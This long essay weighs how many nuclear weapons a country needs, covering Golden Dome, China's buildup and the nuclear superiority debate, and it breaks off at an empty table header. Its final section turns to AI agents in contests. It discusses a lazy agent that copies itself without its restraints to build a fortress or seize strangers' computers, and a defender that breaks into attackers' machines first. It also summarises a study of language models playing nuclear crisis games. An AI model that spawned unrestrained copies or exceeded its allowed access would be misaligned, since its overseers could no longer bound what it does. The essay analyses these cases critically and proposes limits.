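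In 1960 Wohlstetter criticised supporters of minimum deterrence for making this sound easy. He wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that missiles at fixed, unprotected sites overseas would probably not survive a well-coordinated attack. The weapons are also useless if nobody can give the order to fire. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* lists the decision centres and the communications between them among the things that must survive. The command system remained a weak point for decades. In 1985 Feiveson and colleagues reported that the designers of the American system expected it, even after a planned upgrade, to withstand at most a few hundred warheads before losing control of the arsenal.

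Submarines offered a way around much of the problem. An attacker can't aim at a submarine it can't find, so extra warheads don't help. If 12 of a country's 20 submarines are at sea and hidden, those 12 survive whether the enemy has 1,000 warheads or 10,000. The size of the force the country needs is then nearly fixed again, until the enemy gets better at finding submarines.

Missiles in silos are easier to find, so it matters how many warheads an attacker must use to destroy them. Feiveson and colleagues assumed that two warheads aimed at a silo would destroy the missile inside 80% of the time. If the missile carries ten warheads, as the Soviet SS-18 did, those two warheads destroy eight on average. If it carries one, they destroy an average of 0.8, so the attacker uses up its own force faster than it destroys its enemy's.

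They therefore proposed that each superpower keep 2,000 warheads of 100 kilotons, with only one warhead on each ballistic missile. They calculated that about half would survive a first strike, leaving roughly 200 equivalent megatons before allowing for weapons that fail. That is about where McNamara's curve reaches 20% of the population. The result depended mainly on how many submarines were at sea and how many bombers were on alert, and hardly at all on how many warheads the attacker used. They also wanted limits on missile flight tests and on equipment for hunting submarines, since better technology could invalidate the calculation.

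### The 1972 limits on missile defence

A missile defence can leave a rival with too few warheads, even though it looks like the least threatening weapon a country could own. If it stops half of the warheads that reach it, the rival needs twice as many to be sure of retaliating. The rival may also reasonably fear a first strike, because a defence that couldn't stop a full attack might stop the few missiles the rival had left after being struck first.

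In the 1960s Glenn Kent, an air force general, spent most of a year comparing ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including interceptors, shelters and strikes on Soviet weapons. Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he concluded the Soviet Union could overcome any such investment by spending less on a larger attack. Encryption is the reverse, because the defender can stay ahead with little effort. The Pentagon's analysts also found that a great many people would die in a nuclear exchange whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 52.

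In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two superpowers agreed to leave themselves almost undefended. After an amendment in 1974, each could have only 100 interceptors at a single site. If each interceptor stopped one warhead, a country that needed 400 warheads to arrive would need 500 to reach the defences. With half surviving the first strike and 80% of those working, it would have to start with 1,250 warheads instead of 1,000. Without a limit on defences, neither side could have known how many more warheads it would need. The treaty didn't cap offensive forces, and both sides kept adding warheads for other purposes, but it removed one reason to add more. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

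### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. Earlier American defences were meant mainly to stop small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Senator Jeff Merkley, who opposes the plan, called it a fundamental shift because it is explicitly meant to counter Russian and Chinese nuclear forces.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 60% of that. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO assumed 7,800 of them, which could engage only ten missiles at once. The interceptors keep moving in low orbits, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to help.

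That works out at 780 interceptors in orbit and roughly $72 billion over 20 years for every missile engaged. A rival that could launch 20 missiles together from one area would exceed this layer's capacity, and the United States would need thousands more interceptors to catch up. A missile costs a tiny fraction of $72 billion, so Kent's conclusion still seems to hold for this part of the system.

The full system in the CBO's estimate has other layers, and the CBO thinks it could engage every missile in an attack by a country like North Korea or in a small attack by Russia or China. But a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it. Breaking Defense reports that the CBO also warned that engaging every missile would not necessarily stop them all.

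The Pentagon expects to spend much less, about $185 billion according to General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports his complaint that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost* notes that the gap may also mean the Pentagon is planning something smaller.

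The missile defence analyst Tom Karako gives another reason for building Golden Dome. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is partly meant to stop conventional missiles, which can now do strategic damage to the United States without necessarily provoking nuclear retaliation. His argument is serious because the threat of nuclear retaliation is least believable against an attack that isn't nuclear. But Russian and Chinese planners can't be sure that interceptors built for conventional missiles would let nuclear ones through. Eliason and Lynch think that pursuing the system could put the two countries' ability to retaliate at risk for a time, whether or not it ever works as intended.

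### Why China is building more

For decades China was the main example of a large power that seemed content with a small nuclear force. The Pentagon estimates that its stockpile was still in the low 200s in 2020. By 2024 it was in the low 600s, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The latest figures in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) come from the Federation of American Scientists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI):

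| Country | Military stockpile | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 | About 1,800 |
| United States | About 3,700 | About 1,800 |
| China | About 620 | About 34 |

China's growth seems to have slowed. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, down from an average of about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024. To get from 620 warheads to 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add 76 a year. Outsiders don't know how many missiles China will put in its new silos or how much plutonium and enriched uranium it will produce. Kristensen (2025), in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, thought that one Pentagon projection had simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2021.

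Even China's present force is hard to describe. A Pentagon draft reported by Dnevni avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa* said that China had probably placed more than 100 long-range missiles in three new silo fields. That is compatible with SIPRI's estimate of 34 deployed warheads only if most of those missiles have no warheads mounted.

One of three main explanations for the growth is that China has kept the same aim but faces a different adversary. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the country's leaders have always sized the force according to who they thought the main adversary was. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and judged it sufficient. The same strategy may call for a force of a different size against the United States. The Chinese embassy in Washington also told reporters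 that China keeps its nuclear forces at the lowest level its security requires.

The survivability arithmetic shows that this could be true. Suppose China wants 50 warheads to reach the United States. If it expects a quarter of its warheads to get there, it needs 200. If better American missiles, submarine hunting and interceptors reduce the share to 8%, it needs 625. These shares are invented, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real ones. The silos fit this explanation fairly well. An attacker using two warheads per silo would need 200 to attack 100 missiles, and more if China also had identical-looking empty silos.

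Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, gives a more political explanation. As Semafor summarises it, the build-up came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and it was meant to undermine Americans' confidence in their country's overall dominance. If so, China could not decide when to stop by calculating how much damage its weapons could do, because the right size would depend on how Americans reacted to the build-up. Zhao also says that many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know their own government's nuclear strategy.

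American officials often describe a larger ambition. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites an air force general who called the expansion part of a project to reshape the Indo-Pacific region and challenge American interests, and Trump, who predicted in October 2025 that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years. To match the present American stockpile by then, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, about 30 times the number SIPRI thinks it added in 2025 and several times what the Pentagon projects. China could still want parity eventually, but there's little evidence that it will reach it soon.

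The size of the stockpile doesn't yet show which explanation is right, because 1,000 warheads would be consistent with all of them. If the first is right, growth should level off once China is confident that enough warheads would survive an attack, unless American defences keep improving. If China wants parity, the stockpile should keep growing towards the American total. China's secrecy doesn't show which explanation is right either, since a country with a small force has good reason to hide how many weapons it has and where they are.

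China's stockpile had roughly tripled before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so the shield can't have started the build-up, but it could affect how large the arsenal becomes. A defence that stops ten missiles would make little difference to a Russian attack with hundreds, but if an American first strike left China with only 15, the same defence would stop most of its retaliation.

No treaty now limits any of the three arsenals. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, and China has never accepted a limit. As in Richardson's model, a third rival makes the contest harder to settle, since each country has to consider how much of its own force would survive if the other two attacked together.

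## Nuclear superiority: the case for more and the evidence

If minimum deterrence is right, a country that can retaliate after any attack gains nothing from having more nuclear weapons than its rival. Supporters of nuclear superiority, meaning a force larger or more capable than the opponent's, think it would reduce the country's deaths if a nuclear war happened anyway, better protect its allies, and give it an advantage in crises. Superiority is a positional goal, because doubling both arsenals leaves the same country ahead. But a country might want superiority for a reason that isn't positional, such as keeping its citizens alive.

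### Limiting damage if war comes

A false alarm or a reckless leader could start a nuclear war despite the threat of retaliation, and a president would then want to save as many people as possible. Strategists call this aim damage limitation. Missile defences can help, but the main method is counterforce, the use of weapons to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces. Reif (2026), a former Pentagon official now at RAND, writes in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* that American strategy has long included damage limitation as far as practicable. Reif also says that China has recently built silos for more than 300 long-range missiles.

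Suppose a rival has 300 missiles in silos, each with one warhead that works 80% of the time. Suppose also that two attacking warheads destroy a silo 80% of the time, as Feiveson and colleagues assumed, and that each extra warhead has the same independent chance of success as each of the first two.

| Attacking warheads per silo | Attacking warheads used | Missiles that survive | Warheads that then reach cities |
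|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 240 |
| 2 | 600 | 60 | 48 |
| 3 | 900 | 27 | 21 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 5 | 4 |

In this example, more warheads save lives. Losing ten cities instead of 48 could spare tens of millions of people, and an advocate of minimum deterrence has to explain why a government shouldn't try to save them.

One answer is that the rival can undo the gain. If it builds another 300 silos, the attacker needs about 2,900 warheads instead of 1,200 to keep the number of rival warheads reaching its own cities at ten. The rival can also hide its missiles. If it put another 30 warheads on submarines the attacker can't find, 24 more would get through in every row of the table.

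If both countries have single-warhead missiles and each wants two warheads for every one the other has, each reacts with a strength of 2. The product of the two strengths is 4, which is above Richardson's limit of 1, so no level of weapons satisfies both countries.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that an advantage in weapons means little while each side can still destroy the other. Charles Glaser, also a political scientist, has argued that a major power can restore its ability to retaliate. If so, pursuing damage limitation would provide little protection and make the rival more fearful. A rival that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike also has a reason to fire them early, so preparing to limit the damage from a war could make war more likely.

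### Whether hidden weapons stay hidden

These replies assume that some of the rival's weapons will survive. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could destroy its rivals' nuclear forces in a first strike, or would soon be able to. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, point out that Lieber and Press also acknowledged the danger that a frightened opponent might act rashly. By 2020, however, Lieber and Press were arguing more explicitly that nuclear competition is rational and that keeping an advantage serves American interests.

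Brendan Green and Austin Long reached a similar view from Cold War history. They argued that American intelligence had become good enough at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles to threaten forces that outsiders assumed were safe. If an attacker could destroy two-thirds of the submarine warheads in the example, eight would reach its cities instead of 24.

This is a good objection to the idea that a country can calculate its minimum force just once, but a weaker argument for superiority. A country whose weapons have become easier to find can build more of them, move them around or keep them ready to fire at short notice, and all three make its rival less safe. The same methods for finding weapons may also work against the leading country's own submarines.

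According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Lieber and Press wrote that both superpowers knew the benefits of nuclear primacy and neither would risk falling behind. That may explain the Cold War race, but a race can be rational for each side and still leave both worse off. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the nuclear balance matters militarily and a country might escape the stalemate. Even in this model, stronger forces clearly improved the country's security only in narrow circumstances. If stronger forces made striking first more attractive, or if the stalemate was fragile, they could get the country better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

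### Protecting allies

The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and others, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Strategists call this extended deterrence. It is harder than deterring an attack on one's own country because, as Preble and Ruiz put it, an attacker may doubt that an American president would trade Boston for Berlin. Supporters of superiority reply that a president who could destroy most of the attacker's missiles first would risk fewer American cities, so the promise would be easier to believe.

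How believable the promise has to be depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Let *v* be the value to it of a successful attack, *C* the cost to it of a nuclear war, and *p* the probability that the attack leads to one. Attacking pays only if (1 − p)v is greater than pC, which means

p < v / (v + C)

If conquest is worth 1 and nuclear war is a loss of 99, a 1% chance of war is enough to cancel the expected gain. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who shared Jervis's view of superiority, similarly argued that the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker when the consequences would be so terrible.

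This reply works best against a large invasion. An attacker that seizes one small island may believe the chance of a nuclear response is close to zero. American troops on the island might raise that chance more than another thousand warheads at home. Allies also have to believe the promise, and they may want much more than a 1% chance that the United States will keep it.

### Who backs down in a crisis

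Matthew Kroenig's theory of nuclear superiority follows from the same formula. Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, developed it in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) and later in a book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). The theory builds on Thomas Schelling's idea of brinkmanship. A leader can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute, because that would be suicidal. But a leader can put forces on alert or send ships towards the other side's ships, which raises the risk of a war that nobody chose. The side willing to run more risk wins the dispute, unless that war happens.

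Suppose countries A and B are quarrelling over something worth 1 to each, and a nuclear war would cost B 99. B will hold out as long as the risk of war is below 1%. A has the superior force and would lose only about 49, so it will hold out until the risk reaches 2%. If both know this and the risk rises slowly, B gives way at 1%. On this theory, superiority helps even when both countries are sure to be able to retaliate.

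But having half as many cities destroyed may not be half as bad. Suppose leaders rate the harm of losing ten cities at 90 and of losing 100 at 99. The country that would lose ten tolerates a risk of 1/91, or about 1.1%, and the country that would lose 100 tolerates 1%. A tenfold advantage in cities then barely changes the risk a country will tolerate. Numbers like these fit Bundy's view that leaders would find the loss of even one city catastrophic. Kroenig believes that the expected harm from a nuclear war varies meaningfully and that leaders act on the difference.

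A difference in stakes can also outweigh a difference in arsenals. If the dispute matters three times as much to B as to A, B will tolerate a risk of 3/102, or about 2.9%, and A will give way first.

Preble and Ruiz argue that Kroenig's theory contradicts itself because it favours aiming at weapons but measures the harm of war in deaths. This objection seems mistaken, because a country that destroys its enemy's missiles saves its own people, so deaths are the natural measure of whether counterforce has worked. Their stronger objection is that the theory leaves out the personalities and accidents that decide real crises.

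### Kroenig's twenty crises

Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the established International Crisis Behavior dataset. He divided them into 26 pairs of opponents and entered each pair twice, once from each country's side, for 52 observations. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

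Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, political scientists who had published a rival study in the same issue of the same journal, looked at the 20 crises and found little sign of this. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted ten wins for the superior side and compared its record to a coin flip. They repeated in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013) that the two sides had won at similar rates. Sorting the crises in their own list by who won gives a different picture:

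| Who won | Crises | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Only the superior side | Cuba 1962, Congo 1964, Cienfuegos 1970, Yom Kippur War 1973, Afghanistan 1979, Taiwan Strait 1995, Kargil 1999, Indian Parliament attack 2001 | 8 |
| States on both sides of the nuclear balance | Suez 1956, Six-Day War 1967 | 2 |
| Only the inferior side | Berlin Wall 1961, Angola 1975 | 2 |
| Nobody | Korea 1950, Berlin deadline 1958, Sino-Soviet border 1969, War of Attrition 1970, Able Archer 1983, Nicaragua 1984, Kashmir 1990, Indian and Pakistani tests 1998 | 8 |

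Kroenig (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* that the superior side won ten of the 20 crises, but the inferior side didn't win all of the other ten, because eight had no winner. He is right on the raw rates. By his count, superior states achieved their goals 53% of the time and inferior states 15%. Counting each crisis once, at least one superior state succeeded in 55% of them and at least one inferior state in 20%.

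Sechser and Fuhrmann separately object to counting every crisis twice, which doesn't change the rates but makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The table has ten crises with a clear winner on one side of the nuclear balance, and the superior side won eight. A fair coin would come up heads at least eight times in ten about 5.5% of the time. Counting each result twice makes the record 16 in 20 without any new evidence, and a fair coin would produce at least 16 heads in 20 only about 0.6% of the time.

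Kroenig answered that researchers normally count participants because both sides in a crisis can succeed or fail. His statistical method also groups related observations to keep them from counting as independent evidence. Sechser and Fuhrmann found errors in the variable used for grouping. When they corrected them, his main results held but were weaker.

How allies are counted matters more. In the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France. The United States had the larger arsenal, so the crisis should count against the theory that nuclear superiority helps states prevail. But the Soviet Union was also paired separately with Britain and with France, which both had fewer weapons than it did. Each of these pairs was entered twice, which produced four observations in the theory's favour. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account,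 the effect of superiority disappeared.

Kroenig objected that allies don't always act as a team. At Suez in 1956, the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw while the Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear weapons, so he thought it absurd to credit Britain with the American arsenal. He preferred to leave out every state with a nuclear-armed protector, and his main findings held when he did. Both sides have a point, since American weapons protected Britain in Berlin but not at Suez. With so few crises, the choice between reasonable coding rules can determine whether the analysis finds a strong result or none.

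What counts as winning is also unclear. In 1964 the United States helped fly Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Sechser and Fuhrmann don't think this shows that a superior arsenal coerced anyone. They raise a similar objection to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995, because American forces were at most deterring an attack. Without these two crises, the superior side's record falls to six wins against two, which a fair coin would match or beat about 14% of the time. Even the Cuban missile crisis was partly a bargain, since Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

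The United States had five of the eight clear wins for the superior side, and India had two, both over Pakistan. These countries also had bigger economies than their opponents, and India had the larger army. Kroenig's regressions adjust for conventional strength, but 20 crises are too few to support many adjustments. The figure of "over ten times" depends on the statistical model, because 53% is only about three and a half times 15%.

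*Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, reanalysed the 26 pairs and found that a force able to survive an attack mattered more than a larger one. That would support the case for minimum deterrence, but the reanalysis rests on the same handful of crises, so it can't settle the question either. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald studied three crises in detail and, like Kroenig, found that superiority helped.

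### Whether nuclear threats work

Sechser and Fuhrmann's own study, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), addressed a different question by examining more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is meant to make an opponent change something, for example by giving up territory, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to keep things as they are. Threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and threats from other states succeeded more than 30% of the time. The study found no advantage for states with superior arsenals.

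Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons. First, nuclear weapons are bad at capturing things, since Pakistan couldn't win Kashmir by making it uninhabitable. Second, carrying out a nuclear threat would harm the attacker far more than the prize would usually benefit it. A state that demands land has been living without it, so its opponent has good reason to doubt that the state would use nuclear weapons to get it.

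Kroenig (2013) thought the dataset must be faulty because it implied that weak states are better at coercion than strong ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that weak states often have strong reasons to resist a powerful challenger, including their reputation and domestic politics. As Kroenig pointed out, this explains why a powerful state's threats might fail but doesn't fully explain why a weak state's threats would do better.

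Selection may explain part of the puzzle. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note that states decide whether to enter a crisis based on their interests and military strength, so those still involved as it escalates tend to be fairly evenly matched. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes. Its opponents give way in 50 of them before anyone makes a threat. It makes threats in the other 50, and ten succeed. A state without nuclear weapons also has 100 disputes, but its opponents give way early in only 20. It makes threats in the other 80, and 24 succeed. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 20% for the nuclear state and 30% for the other, although the nuclear state got its way in 60 disputes and the other in 44.

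Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to adjust for selection and still found no nuclear advantage, while Kroenig found one after adjusting for it. None of them can observe the disputes that ended quietly, so both adjustments depend on assumptions.

But if superiority made opponents give way before a crisis began, they should start fewer crises against superior states. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested this with new data on strategic arsenals. Having the superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis, and the result held for several measures of the balance. This is evidence against the idea that superiority wins large concessions from other nuclear powers before a crisis begins, but it doesn't rule out such concessions from countries without nuclear weapons.

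A nuclear state should have its greatest advantage when it threatens a state without nuclear weapons. But according to Preble and Ruiz, a later book by Sechser and Fuhrmann found that such threats succeeded only 16% of the time.

Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, says that statistical studies of nuclear superiority have produced conflicting results. In the raw record, superior states win crises more often, but the difference is too small to show that their extra warheads caused the wins. The record therefore gives a government very little basis for predicting what another 500 warheads would achieve.

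### The American debate after New START

The end of New START, which limited deployed strategic warheads to 1,550, made this a practical question for the United States. *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (Amato, 2026) proposes a near-term force of roughly 2,400 warheads, about 55% above that limit. The force would have about 900 warheads on land-based missiles, 1,440 on submarines and 60 bombers. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried.

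Amato wants the United States to be able to attack the nuclear forces of either Russia or China and still have enough left to deter or fight the other, with something in reserve for North Korea. He doesn't think it needs to equal the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined. He also argues that counting warheads hides practical problems. For example, a conventional war could destroy bombers before they were needed for a nuclear mission, and a missile aimed at one country might have to fly over another.

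Amato builds his total from increases to each part of the force and doesn't publish a list of targets. But aiming two warheads at each of 300 new Chinese silos would take 600 warheads, most of the 850 he wants to add. If China built another 300 silos, the United States would need 600 more warheads by the same reasoning. He accepts that the United States might later need more than 2,400 if its security doesn't improve, or fewer if Russia and China become interested in arms control.

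In *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, Lyons (2026), an air force major, starts from the possibility that Russia and China cause crises at the same time. Forces that the United States would normally hold in reserve might then already be in use. Lyons considers a moderate expansion that would raise the planned number of B-21 bombers from at least 100 to about 145 and add a nuclear cruise missile launched from submarines or ships. He calls this a floor, and by 2035 he wants a force with more depth, including 288 B-21s, that would still be adequate if American programmes ran late or rival forces grew faster than expected.

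Lyons says his goal is "not numerical superiority", and much of what he asks for would do little to outnumber rivals. Basing weapons near Asian allies, for example, might reassure those allies even if the total number of weapons stayed the same. But a force built with a margin for rivals' unexpected growth has to grow again once that growth uses up the margin. Lyons gives benchmarks for 2035 but doesn't say what would make further growth unnecessary.

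In a report for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, Preble and Ruiz say the United States should stop at what they call sufficiency, which is essentially minimum deterrence. They argue that anything more looks like preparation for a first strike and invites countermeasures. They criticise several prominent officials and experts for demanding a larger force without saying how large would be enough. However, their report deliberately covers only deterring nuclear attacks on a country's own territory, so it leaves out the protection of allies, which they acknowledge drove much of American strategy in the Cold War.

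Reif sees no immediate need for a larger American force, though he agrees that China may eventually build enough to require one. Under Obama, officials concluded that the United States could meet its main targeting objectives with about a third fewer deployed weapons than New START allowed. That leaves about 500 warheads to spare, enough to aim two at each of 250 silos. The United States could also load more warheads onto its missiles during a crisis if it had enough warning. Amato thinks the world has changed too much since the Obama administration to rely on the 500-warhead margin.

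He adds that Russia and China could cancel the advantage of an American increase by expanding their own arsenals. Russia has said it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. That promise is hard to verify now that the treaty is gone, but if Russia means it, an American decision to deploy 2,400 warheads would change the number of Russian warheads the United States has to plan against.

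### Enough for what

Much of this disagreement comes from people using "enough" for different aims.

| Aim | What the required level depends on | Is there a fixed target? |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate against one rival | Its cities and industry | Yes, for the warheads that must arrive. The stock needed rises if the rival gets better at destroying or intercepting them |
| Retaliate against two rivals at once | The cities and industry of both | Yes, at a higher level and with the same condition |
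| Answer a limited attack without starting an all-out war | Having the right kinds of weapon in the right places | Roughly, since a modest number of each kind may do |
| Protect allies | What attackers and allies believe | Yes if a small chance of retaliation is enough, no if it takes damage limitation |
| Limit the damage a rival can do | How many weapons the rival has and how well it hides them | Only if the rival stops at some level |
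| Prevail in crises through a larger arsenal | The size of the rival's arsenal | No |

Amato's aims include inflicting unacceptable damage and limiting damage to the United States and its allies, so part of his figure of 2,400 could stay fixed while the rest depends on what Russia and China build. Reif asks whether the United States must be able to limit damage from both rivals at once, or from only one while deterring the other by retaliation. The answer could change the number of warheads needed by hundreds.

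A country's goal also affects whether its rival can stop building weapons. Suppose the United States wants no more than ten Chinese warheads to be able to reach it after an American first strike, and China wants at least 50 to get through. No pair of arsenals can satisfy both countries. China's target stays at 50, but every American improvement raises the number of missiles China must build to meet it. If the United States also aimed only at retaliation, both countries could have enough weapons at the same time.

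## Ways to bound an AI system used in a contest

Suppose an online shop has 500 computers, and criminals try to break into them every week. The shop buys an AI system to defend its network, and its managers have to decide what the system should aim for, much as a government has to decide what its nuclear force is for. They consider three instructions.

| Instruction | When the system can stop | What the instruction encourages |
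|---|---|---|
| "No intrusions" | Never, because one more check always lowers the risk a little | Tightening controls until staff can barely work, or breaking into the attackers' computers first |
| "Fewer intrusions than our competitors" | When it is ahead, until a competitor improves | Keeping quiet about a new attack that competitors haven't noticed |
| "Restore service within four hours, on our own machines, within a set budget" | When the shop is running again or the money has gone | Keeping good backups and practising with them |

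Attackers can increase the effort that any of these instructions takes, but only the third lets the managers know in advance how much the system may spend and what it may touch. This is partly because the managers accept that some attackers will get in. Like a country that relies on assured retaliation, the shop needs to be able to act after an attack. The third instruction is also incomplete, since getting the website working again doesn't recover stolen customer records. The managers would need a separate rule for those, such as deleting records the shop no longer uses.

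### Whether opponents can exploit a predictable agent

faul sname's case for homeostatic agents, in the LessWrong thread, was that others can predict them. One critic in the thread thought this was exactly what was wrong with them. An opponent who knows which quantity an agent regulates can manipulate that quantity, or the signal the agent uses to measure it, in ways the designer never allowed for. The critic concluded that such agents work well only as tools under their owner's full control, and would fail at keeping law and order or winning a war. As attackers get better, defenders have to optimise harder just to avoid losing.

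The shop could easily have this problem if its defender disconnects any computer that raises more than 50 alerts an hour. An attacker could send junk traffic to the payment server on the busiest day of the year, causing the defender to disconnect it and take the shop offline.

faul sname replied that maximisers have the same weakness, because another agent can exploit any gap between a maximiser's model of the world and the world itself. A defender that maximised the number of attacks it blocked, for example, could run up a huge score on feeble ones while a serious one got through. The critic answered that a truly unbounded maximiser would take such manipulation into account. Perhaps it would, but nobody can build an agent with unlimited foresight. Even the superhuman Go program KataGo lost to an attacker that plays badly.

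The critic also argued that whatever makes an agent's interests easy to work out lets an opponent list its weaknesses. This is a better objection, but an agent can be predictable in some respects without being predictable in all of them. The poker program Cepheus randomises its play, so an opponent who knows its exact strategy still wins almost nothing from it. Similarly, a network defender could disclose when it will stop but keep secret where it looks for intruders.

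faul sname also thought that predictable agents make better allies. The shop's competitors could safely share warnings with a system that only wants its own service back within four hours. They would be foolish to share them with a system told to have fewer intrusions than they do. Another participant objected that a maximiser could imitate a homeostatic agent and break character only on the rare occasion when betrayal paid. So the advantage depends on whether competitors can check what the system really aims for, and it does nothing to placate the criminals, who aren't looking for partners.

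### Mild agents that build strong ones

An agent with modest aims might hand its work to a less restrained agent. A commenter on Pihlakas's essay about homeostasis imagined a slightly lazy AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It won't build a fortress around the bin to remove a tiny risk of theft, because that is too much work. But it could rent a server, copy its code there with the laziness removed, and leave the copy to build the fortress.

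Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and said that homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs. But he argued that the copy could still harm the main agent's other targets, because the main agent is responsible for whatever its copy does, including if the fortress uses up the wire or blocks the workshop. Extra walls also bring diminishing returns. Whoever orders 100 paperclips will normally collect them, so the agent has no reason to guard the bin forever.

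This answer covers only the harms that the agent's own targets measure. If the copy takes over a stranger's computers and none of the targets covers harm to strangers, the penalty in Pihlakas's formula doesn't change. An agent in a contest also has more to gain from making a copy. The paperclip agent's copy makes it only slightly more certain, but a copy might let a defender that is losing to a skilled attacker win the contest.

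The shop can reduce the danger by applying its limits to the results, whoever produces them. Spending by any program the defender starts should count against the defender's budget. Otherwise, with a $50,000 limit, each copy of the defender could spend its own $50,000. The defender should also need permission to start another agent.

### Whether restraint can survive competition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked a more general version of this question in a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?" He argued that even if people learn to give AI systems good values, systems with worse values might beat them. He separated two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend less, so they can gain by coordinating. But some values may put whoever holds them at a disadvantage, and then coordination may not help.

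The usual reason for optimism is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that an agent with good values can copy whatever a paperclip maximiser does to gain resources, and differ only in how it uses them at the end. Carlsmith lists ways this could fail: the good agent may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile humans to protect, or lose time by stopping to reflect. His extreme case is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It likes weapons, so nobody could talk it out of an arms race, and it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.

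How much a handicap matters depends on the contest. If restraint makes a side's effort 10% less effective, and the odds follow Tullock's raffle, its chance of winning an otherwise even contest falls from 50% to 47%. If the stronger side always wins, the handicapped side loses every time. Carlsmith is particularly concerned with advantages that accumulate, which are worse still. Suppose two rivals start equal and the ruthless one grows 1% faster each round. After 100 rounds the restrained one holds 27% of the total, and after 500 rounds less than 1%.

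A defender can sometimes accept a handicap because it doesn't have to match the attacker's strength. The shop survives if it can restore its backups, even if the criminals get richer every year. Carlsmith calls the talk abstract, and it offers no measurements. His tentative view is that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least against locusts. But he finds such limits frightening, because whoever enforces them could also use them to stop all growth or to rule as a tyrant.

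### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested what language models do when a crisis rewards them for winning. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

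Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The models read a description of each option but didn't see its numerical rank. The side that chose the higher-ranked option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

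Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. Twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The win counts below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline | Games in which it reached the rung of tactical nuclear use | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
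|---|---|---|---|---|---|
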